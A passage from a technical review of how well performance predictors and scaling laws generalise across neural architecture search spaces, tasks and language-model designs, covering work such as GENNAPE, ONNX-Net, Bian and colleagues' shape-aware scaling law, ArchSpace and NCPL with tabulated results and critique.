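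Correlations are much lower between more distant search spaces. When ONNX-Net was trained on NAS-Bench-101 and tested on einspace, its correlation was 0.264 with 200 training networks and 0.155 with 5,000. (The paper labels these figures rho in one table and tau in another.) Training on more networks made the predictions worse, presumably because the predictor learned patterns that hold only in NAS-Bench-101.

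GENNAPE's results on other families of networks show how uneven transfer can be. Mills and colleagues compared it with ranking by FLOPs, and also retrained it briefly on 50 networks from each new family. All figures are Spearman's rho:

| Family | FLOPs alone | GENNAPE, no new networks | GENNAPE, 50 new networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAS-Bench-201 (part) | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| NAS-Bench-301 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
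| ProxylessNAS | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| OFA-MobileNetV3 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| OFA-ResNet | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| HiAML | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Inception | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Two-Path | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Without training on networks from the family being tested, GENNAPE does worse than FLOPs on two of the eight families and about the same on two more. The comparison is too favorable to GENNAPE on NAS-Bench-201, because the reported FLOPs correlation of zero is hard to reconcile with the much higher correlations that two other studies found on the full space.

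GENNAPE averages six predictors: four built on its own graph encoder, a simpler graph network, and the FLOPs count. On OFA-ResNet, all four encoder-based predictors ranked the networks backwards, with correlations between −0.35 and −0.78, but the other two raised the average's correlation to 0.51. The same encoder did well on OFA-MobileNetV3. Someone with a new design and no trained examples would have no obvious way to know whether the encoder would do well or rank the networks backwards.

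These tests all measure how well the predictor ranks networks. Mills and colleagues report mean absolute error on new families only after training on the 50 networks, because the predictor otherwise has no information about the range of accuracies in the family. Even then, the predictions can be poor. On Inception, GENNAPE's main accuracy predictor was off by 0.86 percentage points on average. Accuracies in that family have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, so predicting the family average for every network would have given a mean absolute error of at most 0.75 points.

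### Using a few trained networks from the new space

The last column of the table suggests that training some networks from the new space is a practical solution. With 50 of these networks as examples, GENNAPE's rho on NAS-Bench-301 rises from 0.32 to 0.88. Akhauri and Abdelfattah also got a gain when they moved FLAN from NAS-Bench-101 to NAS-Bench-201, where 50 examples raised rho from about 0.7 to about 0.94.

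Retraining on very few examples can make a predictor worse, however. Akhauri and Abdelfattah also tested FLAN on five transfers between other cell-based spaces. Retraining on four networks from the new space lowered tau in all five cases, while retraining on 16 left it slightly higher than before retraining. Multi-Predict always uses examples from the target, usually ten. It beat a predictor trained from scratch on a conventional encoding in over 85% of transfers between spaces and tasks, but a predictor trained from scratch on so few examples is a weak baseline.

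Two 2026 methods rely even more on trained networks from the target space. In one, RiPPLE, Yang and colleagues partly train 167 to 667 networks, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and use estimates of their final performance to rank the rest of the space. Each network is trained for 12% to 46% of the usual time, and the total training time is at most that of training 150 networks fully. Tau was about 0.85 on NAS-Bench-201, 0.68 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.84 to 0.89 on the width space. On NAS-Bench-NLP, the space of small recurrent language models, it was 0.51, compared with 0.18 for the only other predictor they could run there. With 1,563 example networks from NAS-Bench-201, using early estimates instead of final accuracies lowered tau from 0.91 to 0.86.

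RiPPLE is an impressive way to save compute, but Yang and colleagues reuse only the method across search spaces. They fit a new predictor in each one, so it never has to predict for a kind of network it has no examples of. It predicts performance before training only for the networks they left untrained. Doing the same for a single very large model would require partly training hundreds of models of the same kind and scale.

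Deng and Xiao present their meta-learning predictor as a remedy for poor out-of-distribution performance, but their experiments include no transfer to another architecture space. Meta-learning trains a model to learn from small sets of examples. Their predictor takes a set of trained networks and their accuracies as part of its input, and infers the accuracy of other networks from them. They train it on 10,000 artificial datasets, without which its tau on NAS-Bench-101 falls from 0.57 to 0.28. All 10,000 are resampled from the same 172 trained networks, which come from the space the predictor is tested on. The predictor gives up the same part of the claim as RiPPLE, and it needs fully trained examples.

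### Changing the task

Nearly all of these results come from networks trained on small images with one training recipe per search space, so they provide little evidence about how predictors would handle a change of data or optimizer. None of them tests a predictor trained on image networks on language models, and Qin and colleagues still hope to add attention-based architectures to ONNX-Bench. Some researchers have, however, changed the task.

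When the architectures stay the same, predictors transfer well between similar tasks. Akhauri and Abdelfattah trained FLAN on scene classification and tested it on five other vision tasks, using the same set of cells. With no examples from the new task, tau was 0.83 to 0.84, higher than after training from scratch on 128 examples. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the tasks rank the cells similarly, with correlations of up to 0.87. The predictor was also trained on 1,024 of the 4,096 cells in the space, so about a quarter of the test cells were probably in its training data. For transfer from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, across five other search spaces, tau was between 0.38 and 0.66.

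Transfer helps less as more of the setting changes. FLAN's average gain in tau over training from scratch on 16 networks was 0.47 when only the dataset changed, 0.28 when only the search space changed, 0.17 when both changed, and 0.10 when the task changed as well.

In the hardest test of this kind, Qin and colleagues trained ONNX-Net on CIFAR-10 accuracies and used it to rank einspace networks on eight unusual image-classification tasks, such as adding up three handwritten digits or predicting who won a chess game from a late position. When the training data included einspace networks, tau averaged 0.34, ranging from 0.10 to 0.58. Without them, both the architectures and the task were new to the predictor, and tau averaged 0.20, which means it ordered about 60% of pairs of networks correctly.

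## Language models trained to measure the effect of architecture

The networks in the last two sections were nearly all small image classifiers. A few groups have run similar experiments on language models, training many architectures on the same text with the same recipe. Each run takes more compute, so there are fewer runs, but the results apply directly to transformers. Most of the results are losses, so predicted values can also be compared with measured ones.

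### Ranking transformers by parameter count

In *LiteTransformerSearch*, Javaheripi, de Rosa and colleagues (2022) looked for small transformers that run quickly on ordinary devices. They varied the number of layers, the hidden size (the length of the vector that represents each token), the number of attention heads and the width of the feed-forward layers. The last two could differ from layer to layer, so the search space contains more than 10^54 architectures. They trained 200 random architectures for each of two transformer designs, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL.

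The best predictor they found was the decoder parameter count, which is the number of parameters in the transformer layers, excluding the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Its Spearman correlation with final perplexity was 0.97 on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and 0.99 on LM1B, a larger collection of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so ranking models by either gives the same order. On 1,200 architectures from their search, the correlation was 0.98. Ranking those models by their perplexity after an eighth of the training gave a correlation of only 0.96 and took 2,690 GPU hours.

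Parameter count was a much weaker predictor on the image benchmarks, likely because the language models varied so widely in size. In a sample of 100 GPT-2 models that Javaheripi and colleagues used to check the learning rate, the largest had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, and size is bound to dominate over such a range. A correlation of 0.99 also leaves almost no room for a richer encoding to improve the overall ranking. A richer encoding could only help in choosing among the best models, or among models of the same size.

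Parameter count remained a good predictor among the best models. Javaheripi and colleagues used it to pick the best model for each running time, and the perplexity of these picks differed from that of the true best models by 0.6% on average. They also report that parameter count ranks models accurately within narrower ranges of size.

A predictor that uses only parameter count gives the same prediction for all models of equal size, so any difference between them must come from shape. Javaheripi and colleagues built GPT-2 models of equal size that ranged from two very wide layers to 100 very narrow ones. Perplexity stayed within 12.8% of the median, and within 7% in a similar test on Transformer-XL. A 12.8% increase in perplexity is an increase of 0.12 in loss, which is more than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. But perplexity rose noticeably only in the deepest, narrowest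 GPT-2 models, which few people would want to build. Among more practical shapes, there is much less variation for a richer encoding to predict.

In a public set of translation models, the larger models were worse than the smaller ones at translating Somali and Swahili into English, possibly because there was little training data for those languages.

### Adding shape to the Chinchilla law

Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, measured the effect of shape more precisely. A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (the feed-forward part) processes each token separately. Bian and colleagues describe a model's shape by two numbers:

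- x is the hidden size divided by √N, where N is the number of parameters outside the token tables. They divide by √N because an attention matrix has roughly as many entries as the square of the hidden size, so hidden size tends to grow with √N.
- r is the number of MLP parameters divided by the number of attention parameters.

Their conditional scaling law takes N and the number of training tokens D as given, and adjusts the loss for shape:

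L = L_opt × (a0 + a1 ln x + a2/x) × (b0 + b1 ln r + b2/r)

L_opt is the lowest loss that any shape can reach with that N and D. In principle it comes from the Chinchilla formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The first bracket corrects for hidden size. Its a2/x term is large when the model is too narrow, and its a1 ln x term grows slowly as the model gets wider, so the bracket is U-shaped, with its lowest point at x = a2/a1. The second bracket does the same for the MLP-to-attention ratio, with its lowest point at r = b2/b1. Multiplying the brackets assumes that the best width and the best ratio don't depend on each other. A version that merged x and r into one variable fitted worse.

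Bian and colleagues trained more than 200 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, on 8 to 100 billion tokens from the same mix of text. Within each size they kept the number of layers and the optimizer settings constant. They then ran three extrapolation tests:

1. Fit the law to the 80M models and predict the losses of the 145M models.
2. Fit it to the 80M and 145M models and predict the 297M models.
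3. Fit it to all three sizes and predict the 1B models.

Bian and colleagues report low mean squared errors and high Spearman correlations in all three tests. These results are encouraging, but the tests are easier than they look. Below 1B parameters, they found L_opt by training many shapes and taking the best result instead of calculating it, so the law only had to predict how much worse the other shapes would be. The law also needs fairly ordinary shapes, since the correlation clearly fell when they included models with r below 0.5 or above 5 in the fit.

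For the 3B test, they compared the law's recommended shape with the shape of LLaMA-3.2-3B, one of Meta's open models. They trained both from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They also refitted the law using only the 1B models, and trained the shape which that version recommended:

| 3B model | x | r | Loss | Average on nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2 shape | 0.058 | 3.00 | 2.625 | 61.9 |
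| Law fitted to 80M–1B models | 0.077 | 1.00 | 2.619 | 62.5 |
| Law fitted to 1B models only | 0.076 | 1.23 | 2.606 | 62.5 |

Both recommended shapes beat LLaMA's slightly. Bian and colleagues conclude that the law's coefficients change with model size, and that it may be better to fit the law to models about a third as large as the target. Training models that large would be expensive if the target is a frontier model.

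The last two rows are a reason for caution about all these differences. The two models have the same hidden size and nearly the same number of parameters. The refitted law predicts losses within 0.001 of each other, but the measured losses differ by 0.013. Most of that gap must come from something the law leaves out, perhaps just random variation between runs, and it is about as large as the effects the law is meant to predict.

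### Shape compared with size

The published coefficients let us compare the effect of shape with that of doubling the model's size. The fit to models of up to 297M parameters gave a0 = 2.697, a1 = 0.0974, a2 = 0.0078, b0 = 0.3870, b1 = 0.0063 and b2 = 0.0065. The best shape is therefore x = 0.08 and r = 1.03. Bian and colleagues trained Panda-1B close to this shape, with x = 0.082 and r = 1.07. LLaMA-3.2-1B has x = 0.066 and r = 4.8.

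| | First bracket | Second bracket | Product | Measured loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B shape | 2.5504 | 0.3982 | 1.0157 | 2.803 |
| Panda-1B | 2.5485 | 0.3935 | 1.0028 | 2.782 |

L_opt is the same for both models, so it cancels out of the comparison. The law predicts a loss about 1.3% higher for LLaMA's shape, a difference of 0.036. The measured difference was 0.021, so the prediction was in the right direction but too large.

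When LLaMA shapes were trained on 100 billion tokens, loss fell from 2.803 at 0.97 billion parameters to 2.625 at 2.82 billion. This increase in size is about one and a half doublings, so loss fell by 0.116 per doubling. Replacing LLaMA's shape with the better one reduced loss by less than a fifth as much as doubling the size did. A much worse shape, with x = 0.043 and r = 5, would have a predicted loss 0.06 above the best, which is about half the effect of doubling the size.

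Bian and colleagues also measured perplexity per byte on WikiText. Their own LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 1.715, Panda-1B scored 1.702, and Meta's released LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 1.581. The two LLaMA models have the same architecture, so the gap between them comes from training, and it is about ten times as large as the gap that the change of shape produced.

The law doesn't cover grouped-query attention, a common design choice. In this design, several attention heads share the same keys and values (the vectors that attention uses to look up information from other tokens), which saves memory when the model runs. Bian and colleagues varied the amount of sharing at three model sizes. The loss fluctuated instead of following a U-shaped curve, and the pattern differed between sizes. They suggest this happened because they held the total number of heads constant, so adding query heads meant removing key-value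 heads, and the two changes have opposing effects. They couldn't find a formula for the effect of sharing, so their method tries the possible settings one by one and trains a model for each.

### Small choices with large effects on long context

Loss can also miss differences that matter greatly for a particular capability. In August 2026, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, released 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then on another 10 billion tokens of longer documents, a standard way to teach a model to handle long inputs.

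The models differ in four features, each of which appears in at least one well-known open model family:

- grouped-query attention
- sliding-window attention, in which most layers can only look back 4,096 tokens
- QK norm, an extra step that rescales the vectors attention compares, along with the placement of the other normalization steps
- pretraining on passages of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 (strictly a training choice)

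On HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Bertsch and colleagues checked how well different measurements predicted these scores. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fitted line accounts for:

| Predictor | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Loss at the end of the long-document training | 0.06 |
| Average of 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Pretraining loss | 0.29 |
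| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, before the long-document training | 0.32 |
| Perplexity on WikiText | 0.39 |
| How many of the four features the model has | 0.67 |

The count is a very crude architecture encoding, a whole number from 0 to 4, yet it predicts better than every measurement of the trained model in the table. When Bertsch and colleagues predicted each model from a fit to the other 25, its R² was still 0.61. This is probably the best evidence in this section that an encoding can predict a capability. The differences between architectures also persisted with more training, as the worst architecture still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long documents than the Llama 3 architecture did after one billion.

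The features interact, though. Adding sliding windows lowered performance by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by about 9 points in models with it. A law that treats each choice separately can't capture this interaction, and Bian and colleagues' law treats width and ratio this way. Using the count also requires knowing which features are harmful. Bertsch and colleagues used more than 170,000 GPU hours on these experiments, and the count still can't be used to judge a fifth feature that none of the 26 models has.

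### Rankings that change with scale

So far the models have all been conventional transformers. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten quite different architectures, training more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They used the same text and number of training steps throughout. These are the pretraining losses for five of the architectures:

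| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, found by automated architecture search, performs slightly better than the ordinary Transformer at the smallest size but worse at every other size. Lightweight convolutions perform better than MLP-Mixer at the smallest size but much worse at the largest. Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that takes less computation, improves half as much as the Transformer between the base and large sizes.

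Seven of the architectures have both a small and an XL version that can be fairly compared, giving 21 pairs of architectures. Sixteen pairs have the same order at both sizes, three reverse, and two end in a tie. Small runs are therefore a decent guide to the ranking at larger scale, but not a safe one when two designs are close. Tay and colleagues also used the same training recipe for every architecture, which may have suited some better than others, and models with the same size label don't always need the same compute.

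Changes in the kind of architecture also make "size" harder to define. The Switch Transformer has alternative copies of the feed-forward layer, called sparse experts, and only some of them process any given token. Its base version has 2 billion parameters, nine times as many as the base Transformer, but needs only about 11% more computation per input. Its loss is 1.66, compared with 1.75 for the base Transformer and 1.49 for the XL Transformer, which has 2.9 billion parameters. A scaling law for ordinary transformers, applied to the Switch model's total parameter count, would predict a much lower loss than the model achieves.

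Architectures with equal loss can also differ in ability. The large Transformer, the XL MLP-Mixer and the XL Funnel Transformer (which shortens the input as it passes through the layers) all have a pretraining loss of 1.61. After fine-tuning, they scored 78.3, 58.9 and 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A forecaster who predicted all three losses perfectly still couldn't have told from them that the scores would span 19 points.

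### A separate law for each architecture

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets up a public platform for testing new language-model architectures, with two designs as baselines. The Qwen3.5 design alternates three recurrent layers, which summarize earlier text in a fixed-size memory, with one full-attention layer. The OLMo3 design alternates three sliding-window layers with one full-attention layer.

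Wang and colleagues trained each design at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes (a larger model gets fewer tokens), and for each size they searched over learning rates and batch sizes. They then fitted a separate law to each design:

L = E + (A/M^α + B/D^β)^γ

This is the Chinchilla formula with two changes. M, the training computation per token, replaces the parameter count, which avoids some of the problems with unusual architectures. An added exponent, γ, lets the benefits of size and data reinforce each other. Fitting γ, rather than fixing it at 1 as in the original formula, reduced the average error on the best run for each size and budget from 0.48% to 0.13% for Qwen3.5 and from 0.62% to 0.11% for OLMo3. The full version adds a term for learning rates and batch sizes that aren't optimal.

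To test the laws, Wang and colleagues froze the coefficients and trained four models beyond the largest budget:

| Design | Compute, as a multiple of the largest fitted budget | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0 | 2.6290 | 2.6337 | +0.18% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.4 | 2.5418 | 2.5498 | +0.31% |
| OLMo3 | 3.0 | 2.6131 | 2.6053 | −0.30% |
| OLMo3 | 9.8 | 2.4888 | 2.4766 | −0.49% |

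The mean absolute error is 0.32%, which is impressive for predicting the level of the loss but may not be good enough to choose between the two designs. Qwen3.5 had the lower loss at all five fitted budgets, by 0.03 to 0.05. At 10^21 operations, the laws predict almost a tie, with 2.471 for Qwen3.5 and 2.473 for OLMo3. The errors in the table suggest that the near-tie is wrong, because the Qwen3.5 law has predicted too high and the OLMo3 law too low. Correcting each prediction by that design's latest error puts Qwen3.5 about 0.02 lower.

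The laws are also less accurate when the ratio of training data to model size changes. Wang and colleagues trained 1B versions of Qwen3.5 on about 150 billion tokens, or 130 tokens per parameter. The longest run of that size used to fit the law had about 10 tokens per parameter. The law overestimated the loss in all 11 runs, by about 1% on average, and the best learning rate was 3.6 times the predicted one. Even the largest test run is small by industry standards, since Chinchilla used about 600 times as much compute in 2022.

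### What the need for new runs implies about encodings

Someone who proposes a new architecture on ArchSpace has to train it at all five budgets. If the design is close to a baseline, five runs with the baseline's settings may be enough. Searching over model sizes takes 20 to 30 runs, and tuning the learning rate and batch size as well on the suggested grid multiplies that by 16.

Nothing in Wang and colleagues' formula describes a recurrent layer or a sliding window. Architecture enters it mostly through the choice of which set of coefficients to use, and those coefficients come from training. If an encoding captured how a new kind of layer changes scaling, researchers could calculate the coefficients from the design and skip most or all of the small runs. Wang and colleagues know these architectures in detail but don't try to do this, which is evidence that current encodings don't capture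 the effect.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Small runs take little compute compared with training a full-sized model, so a careful developer would probably do them even with a good encoding available. Predictors have also had very little data to learn from. A predictor of scaling coefficients gets only one training example from each architecture, however many models were used to fit that architecture's scaling law. Tay and colleagues' experiments provide about ten such examples, and ArchSpace started with two. The image predictors typically had dozens or hundreds, all from search spaces much more uniform than the range of possible language models.

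## Predictors learned from public records of training runs

We have few examples of how whole architectures scale, but open research projects have published records of the settings and losses of thousands of individual training runs. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, used about 5,000 of these records to build the closest language-model counterpart to a search predictor. Their Neural Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law (NCPL) predicts the final pretraining loss from the training configuration.

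### How NCPL processes a configuration

The input is a list of named fields. These are the main ones from a sample run that Zhang and colleagues publish:

| Field | Value | Passed to NCPL as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | steplaw | text |
| Model size (million parameters) | 268 | 2.68 |
| Layers | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 16 | 16 |
| Hidden dimension | 9552 | 95.52 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 25 | 25 |
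| Optimizer | adamw | text |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000977 | 9.77 |
| Learning-rate schedule | cosine | text |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 10 |
| Batch size | 960 | 96 |

Only four fields describe the architecture: model size, layers, heads and hidden dimension. Most of the others, including several left out here, describe the optimizer and its settings. (Weight decay is a steady pull of the weights toward zero.)

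The prediction combines a formula with a language model, Qwen3-1.7B:

1. Zhang and colleagues fit the Chinchilla formula to each source of runs, using only the best run for each combination of model size and data size.
2. They subtract the formula's prediction from each run's measured loss. The remainder, or residual, is what NCPL learns to predict. It is 0.0235 for the sample run, so that run's loss was 0.0235 above the formula's value.
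3. Qwen turns the text fields into vectors in its usual way. A small two-layer network turns each rescaled number into a vector of the same length.
4. Qwen processes the whole sequence, and a final linear layer converts the result into one number, the predicted residual.
5. Adding the formula's value gives the predicted loss.

It makes sense that the sample run did a little worse than the formula's value, because its learning rate and batch size were far from the recommended ones. The run comes from StepLaw, a project in which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 models to find the best learning rates and batch sizes. Their rules put the best learning rate at 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307 and the best batch size at 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens. For this run, the rules give a learning rate of 0.0027 and a batch of about 245 passages of 2,048 tokens. The run used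 about a third of that learning rate and nearly four times that batch size.

For the first 20 passes through the data, Zhang and colleagues train only the number network and the final layer. They then train all the weights for another 1,000 passes. They do this for stability, since the new parts start out random and their early errors could damage what Qwen has already learned.

### Results on larger models

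The runs come from two projects. One is StepLaw, and the other is an optimizer comparison by Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which was part of the open Marin project. NCPL trained on 3,225 runs of models with up to 430 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested it on another 796 runs in the same size range, none of which had the same optimizer, model size and data size as a training run. They also tested it on 1,109 runs of larger models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters and up to ten times the compute of any training run. They call these larger runs out-of-distribution, although only the scale is new. These are the results on the larger models:

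| Predictor | Marin, mean absolute error | Marin, Spearman's rho | StepLaw, mean absolute error | StepLaw, Spearman's rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCPL | 0.0168 | 0.930 | 0.0223 | 0.984 |
| NCPL predicting the loss directly | 0.1503 | 0.926 | 0.0988 | 0.961 |
| 135M model trained from scratch | 0.0266 | 0.942 | 0.0199 | 0.991 |
| XGBoost | 0.0325 | 0.923 | 0.0246 | 0.986 |
| Chinchilla formula | 0.0240 | 0.767 | 0.0440 | 0.914 |
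| Separate Chinchilla formula for each optimizer | 0.0211 | 0.806 | – | – |

NCPL's error is 30% lower than the Chinchilla formula's on Marin and 49% lower on StepLaw. A fairer baseline on Marin is the formula fitted separately to each optimizer, and NCPL's error is 20% lower than that baseline's. These improvements are useful, but NCPL's advantage on Marin was much larger on smaller models, where its error was 0.011 compared with 0.057 for the single Chinchilla formula. The advantage shrinks on larger models mostly because the formula is more accurate there. Researchers probably try fewer poor settings when runs are expensive, so a predictor gains less from knowing the settings. At 1.2 billion parameters, for instance, Wen and colleagues used settings extrapolated from smaller models.

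The second row of the table shows how much NCPL depends on the Chinchilla formula. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict the loss itself instead of the residual, its error on the larger Marin models was about six times the formula's, though it still ranked the runs well. On the smaller Marin models, the same change raised the error only from 0.011 to 0.013. So the network learned how settings affect loss, but it didn't learn how loss falls with scale well enough to extrapolate.

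XGBoost did worse than the Chinchilla formula on Marin because decision trees can't extrapolate. Each tree groups runs using thresholds, such as 300 million parameters, and gives every run in a group the same output. The thresholds all lie within the range of the training data, so a model with 1.2 billion parameters gets the same output as one with 430 million and otherwise identical settings. XGBoost most likely predicted the residual too, because its error would probably have been much larger than 0.03 if it had predicted the loss itself. Even so, it applies corrections that suit small models to larger models that need different settings. It still ranks the Marin runs almost as well as NCPL does, so it would be nearly as good for choosing between settings.

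Qwen's general knowledge seems to help only when the configurations are varied. On Marin, the fine-tuned Qwen had an error of 0.0168, compared with 0.0207 for a model of the same size trained from scratch. On StepLaw, where the configurations differ in little besides size, data, learning rate and batch size, the most accurate predictor was the 135-million-parameter model trained from scratch.

### What NCPL learned about training settings

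For fixed model and data sizes, loss is U-shaped as the learning rate or batch size changes. NCPL's predictions follow these curves closely for combinations of model and data size that were not in its training data. Choosing the settings with the lowest predicted loss worked about as well as using a StepLaw-type power law. On larger models, though, the learning rates chosen this way tend to be too high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that NCPL is biased toward the small models in its training data, which use higher rates.

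NCPL also learned how some settings interact. Wen and colleagues found that the Lion optimizer works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, whereas AdamW works best with about 0.1. NCPL correctly predicted that at 520 million parameters, a weight decay of 0.4 or more would hurt AdamW and help Lion. However, its training data included the same interaction in smaller models, so the prediction only required extending it to a larger size.

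That won't always be safe. Wen and colleagues also found that the best new optimizers train models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

### Why it learned so little about architecture

NCPL has four architecture fields, but it had almost no opportunity to learn what a change of architecture does. Wen and colleagues list four model configurations, all with 32 layers, feed-forward layers four times as wide as the hidden size, and one attention head for every 64 units of hidden size. All four have the same values on the two measures of shape that Bian and colleagues use, which are hidden size divided by √N (0.044) and the ratio of MLP to attention parameters (3).

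Li and colleagues list five shapes for their main dense models, one for each model size. Three are small enough for NCPL's training set, as are two of the Marin shapes. Within each source, the parameter count therefore determines the number of layers, the number of heads and the hidden dimension, so these three fields add no information. Comparing the two sources can't isolate the effect of these fields, because the sources also differ in text, tokenizer and the kind of loss recorded. Marin's labels are losses on a separate set of web text, while StepLaw's are smoothed training losses.

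The hidden dimension field also means different things in the two sources. According to Li and colleagues' list of models, the 9552 in the sample is the width of the feed-forward layers, and that model's hidden size is 1,024. In the sample Marin run, the field contains the hidden size, 512. NCPL can use the source field to distinguish the two meanings, but anything it learned about width from one source would be wrong for the other.

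A model's shape affects its loss, and NCPL could have learned this effect. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues trained models of eight shapes, each with 429 million parameters, on 8 billion tokens each, tuning the learning rate and batch size for every shape. The best losses ranged from 2.429 to 2.478, a spread more than twice NCPL's average error on larger models. Zhang and colleagues mention only model size, data size, learning rate and batch size as varying in their StepLaw data, so they don't seem to have used these runs.

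### Failed runs and new designs

NCPL also can't predict whether a run will fail. Zhang and colleagues removed unfinished and unstable runs, runs with a final loss above 4, and runs that ended more than 0.3 above the best loss for the same model and data size. The errors in the table therefore apply only to runs that went reasonably well, and nobody can know before training which runs those will be.

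None of the logs include sparse-expert models or linear attention, an alternative to standard attention that takes less compute, and NCPL has no fields for these features. Zhang and colleagues say that NCPL probably can't extrapolate to a novel architecture or a new dataset. They suggest training it further on logs from the new setting, which might take fewer runs than fitting a new scaling law. According to the model card for *NCPL-intermediate*, the released version that predicts whole loss curves, other settings will probably require at least fine-tuning.

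*Meta Models* (2026) tests this idea by comparing NCPL with TabPFN, a general-purpose predictor for tabular data. On 415 of the larger Marin runs, NCPL had a lower mean absolute error (0.035 compared with 0.046), mostly because it did better on the first 5% of training. On 23 out-of-distribution sparse-expert runs, however, a version of NCPL fine-tuned on sparse-expert models had an error of 0.109, compared with 0.033 for TabPFN. This is only one test, but it suggests that fine-tuning NCPL on a new kind of model can work poorly even when another method predicts the same runs fairly well.

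A formula can also cover some training settings and extrapolate much further. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li, 2026) predicts loss from model size, batch size and the number of weight updates. Its formula was more accurate than a Chinchilla-style law at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. The only architectural information it uses is the parameter count.

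### Larger collections of training logs

Zhang and colleagues hope that researchers will pool their logs to train a shared predictor, which each group could then fine-tune. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) have since assembled a larger and more varied pool, with 17,805 records from public experiment trackers, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and an archive of speed competitions. After filtering, their largest training set had 8,727 runs, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

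They fine-tuned small language models on these logs to predict the rest of a run from its settings and first 20%. They scored forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value. With the largest training set and a short description of each experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.73 on pretraining and 0.71 on fine-tuning. The best method that only extrapolates the curve scored 0.66 and 0.55.

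More training data made predictions for reinforcement learning runs worse. The same model's skill on these runs fell from −0.03 to −0.32 as the training set grew from 918 to 8,727 runs. Much of the added data came from pretraining, so the model may have learned patterns that don't apply to rewards. Similarly, adding more networks from one search space made ONNX-Net's predictions for another worse.

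A predictor's skill also depends heavily on how closely the runs it was trained on resemble the test run. When Zhao and colleagues retrained NCPL on their own data, its skill was 0.79 if the training data included other runs from the same set of experiments as the test run, and 0.28 if it didn't.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses public model checkpoints (copies saved during training) to predict benchmark scores instead of loss. Its predictor takes the accuracies so far and the losses on individual tokens, and forecasts later accuracy on 66 tasks. Its mean absolute error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard scaling-law method. The predictor also worked on model families and architectures that weren't in its training data. However, it needs results from the start of the run, so it can't forecast a model's scores before training begins.

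### Predicting performance from a list of parts

Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, produced a large set of training records in which the architecture varies much more than in NCPL's data. In their system, Genesys, language-model agents propose new architectures and write their code. Genesys trained 1,062 of these designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, with the same optimizer for all of them and a learning rate that depended only on model size.

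Cheng and colleagues encode each design as a list of the names of its units, typically about five. For a GPT-style transformer, the list is GPT, MHA (multi-head attention), GatedMLP, RMSNorm and RotaryPositionalEmbedding. The encoding leaves out the wiring and the size of each unit.

The predictor is Naive Bayes, a simple method that counts how often each name occurs among designs at each level of performance. For a new design, it picks the level at which that combination of names is most likely, assuming that the names occur independently. Performance here means fitness, the average benchmark accuracy across the sizes at which the system trained the design. After fitting the predictor to 848 designs, Cheng and colleagues tested it on 212 others:

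| Fitness | Test designs | Correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.60 | 116 | 101 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 72 | 19 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 16 | 12 |
| Above 0.70 | 8 | 0 |

The predictor's overall accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 54.7% for always guessing the lowest level. It did well on the second-highest level but placed no designs in the highest, so it missed all eight designs at that level, which are the ones a search most needs to find. The test may also have been fairly easy. Genesys creates most designs by changing one unit of an earlier design, so many test designs were probably similar to designs in the training set.

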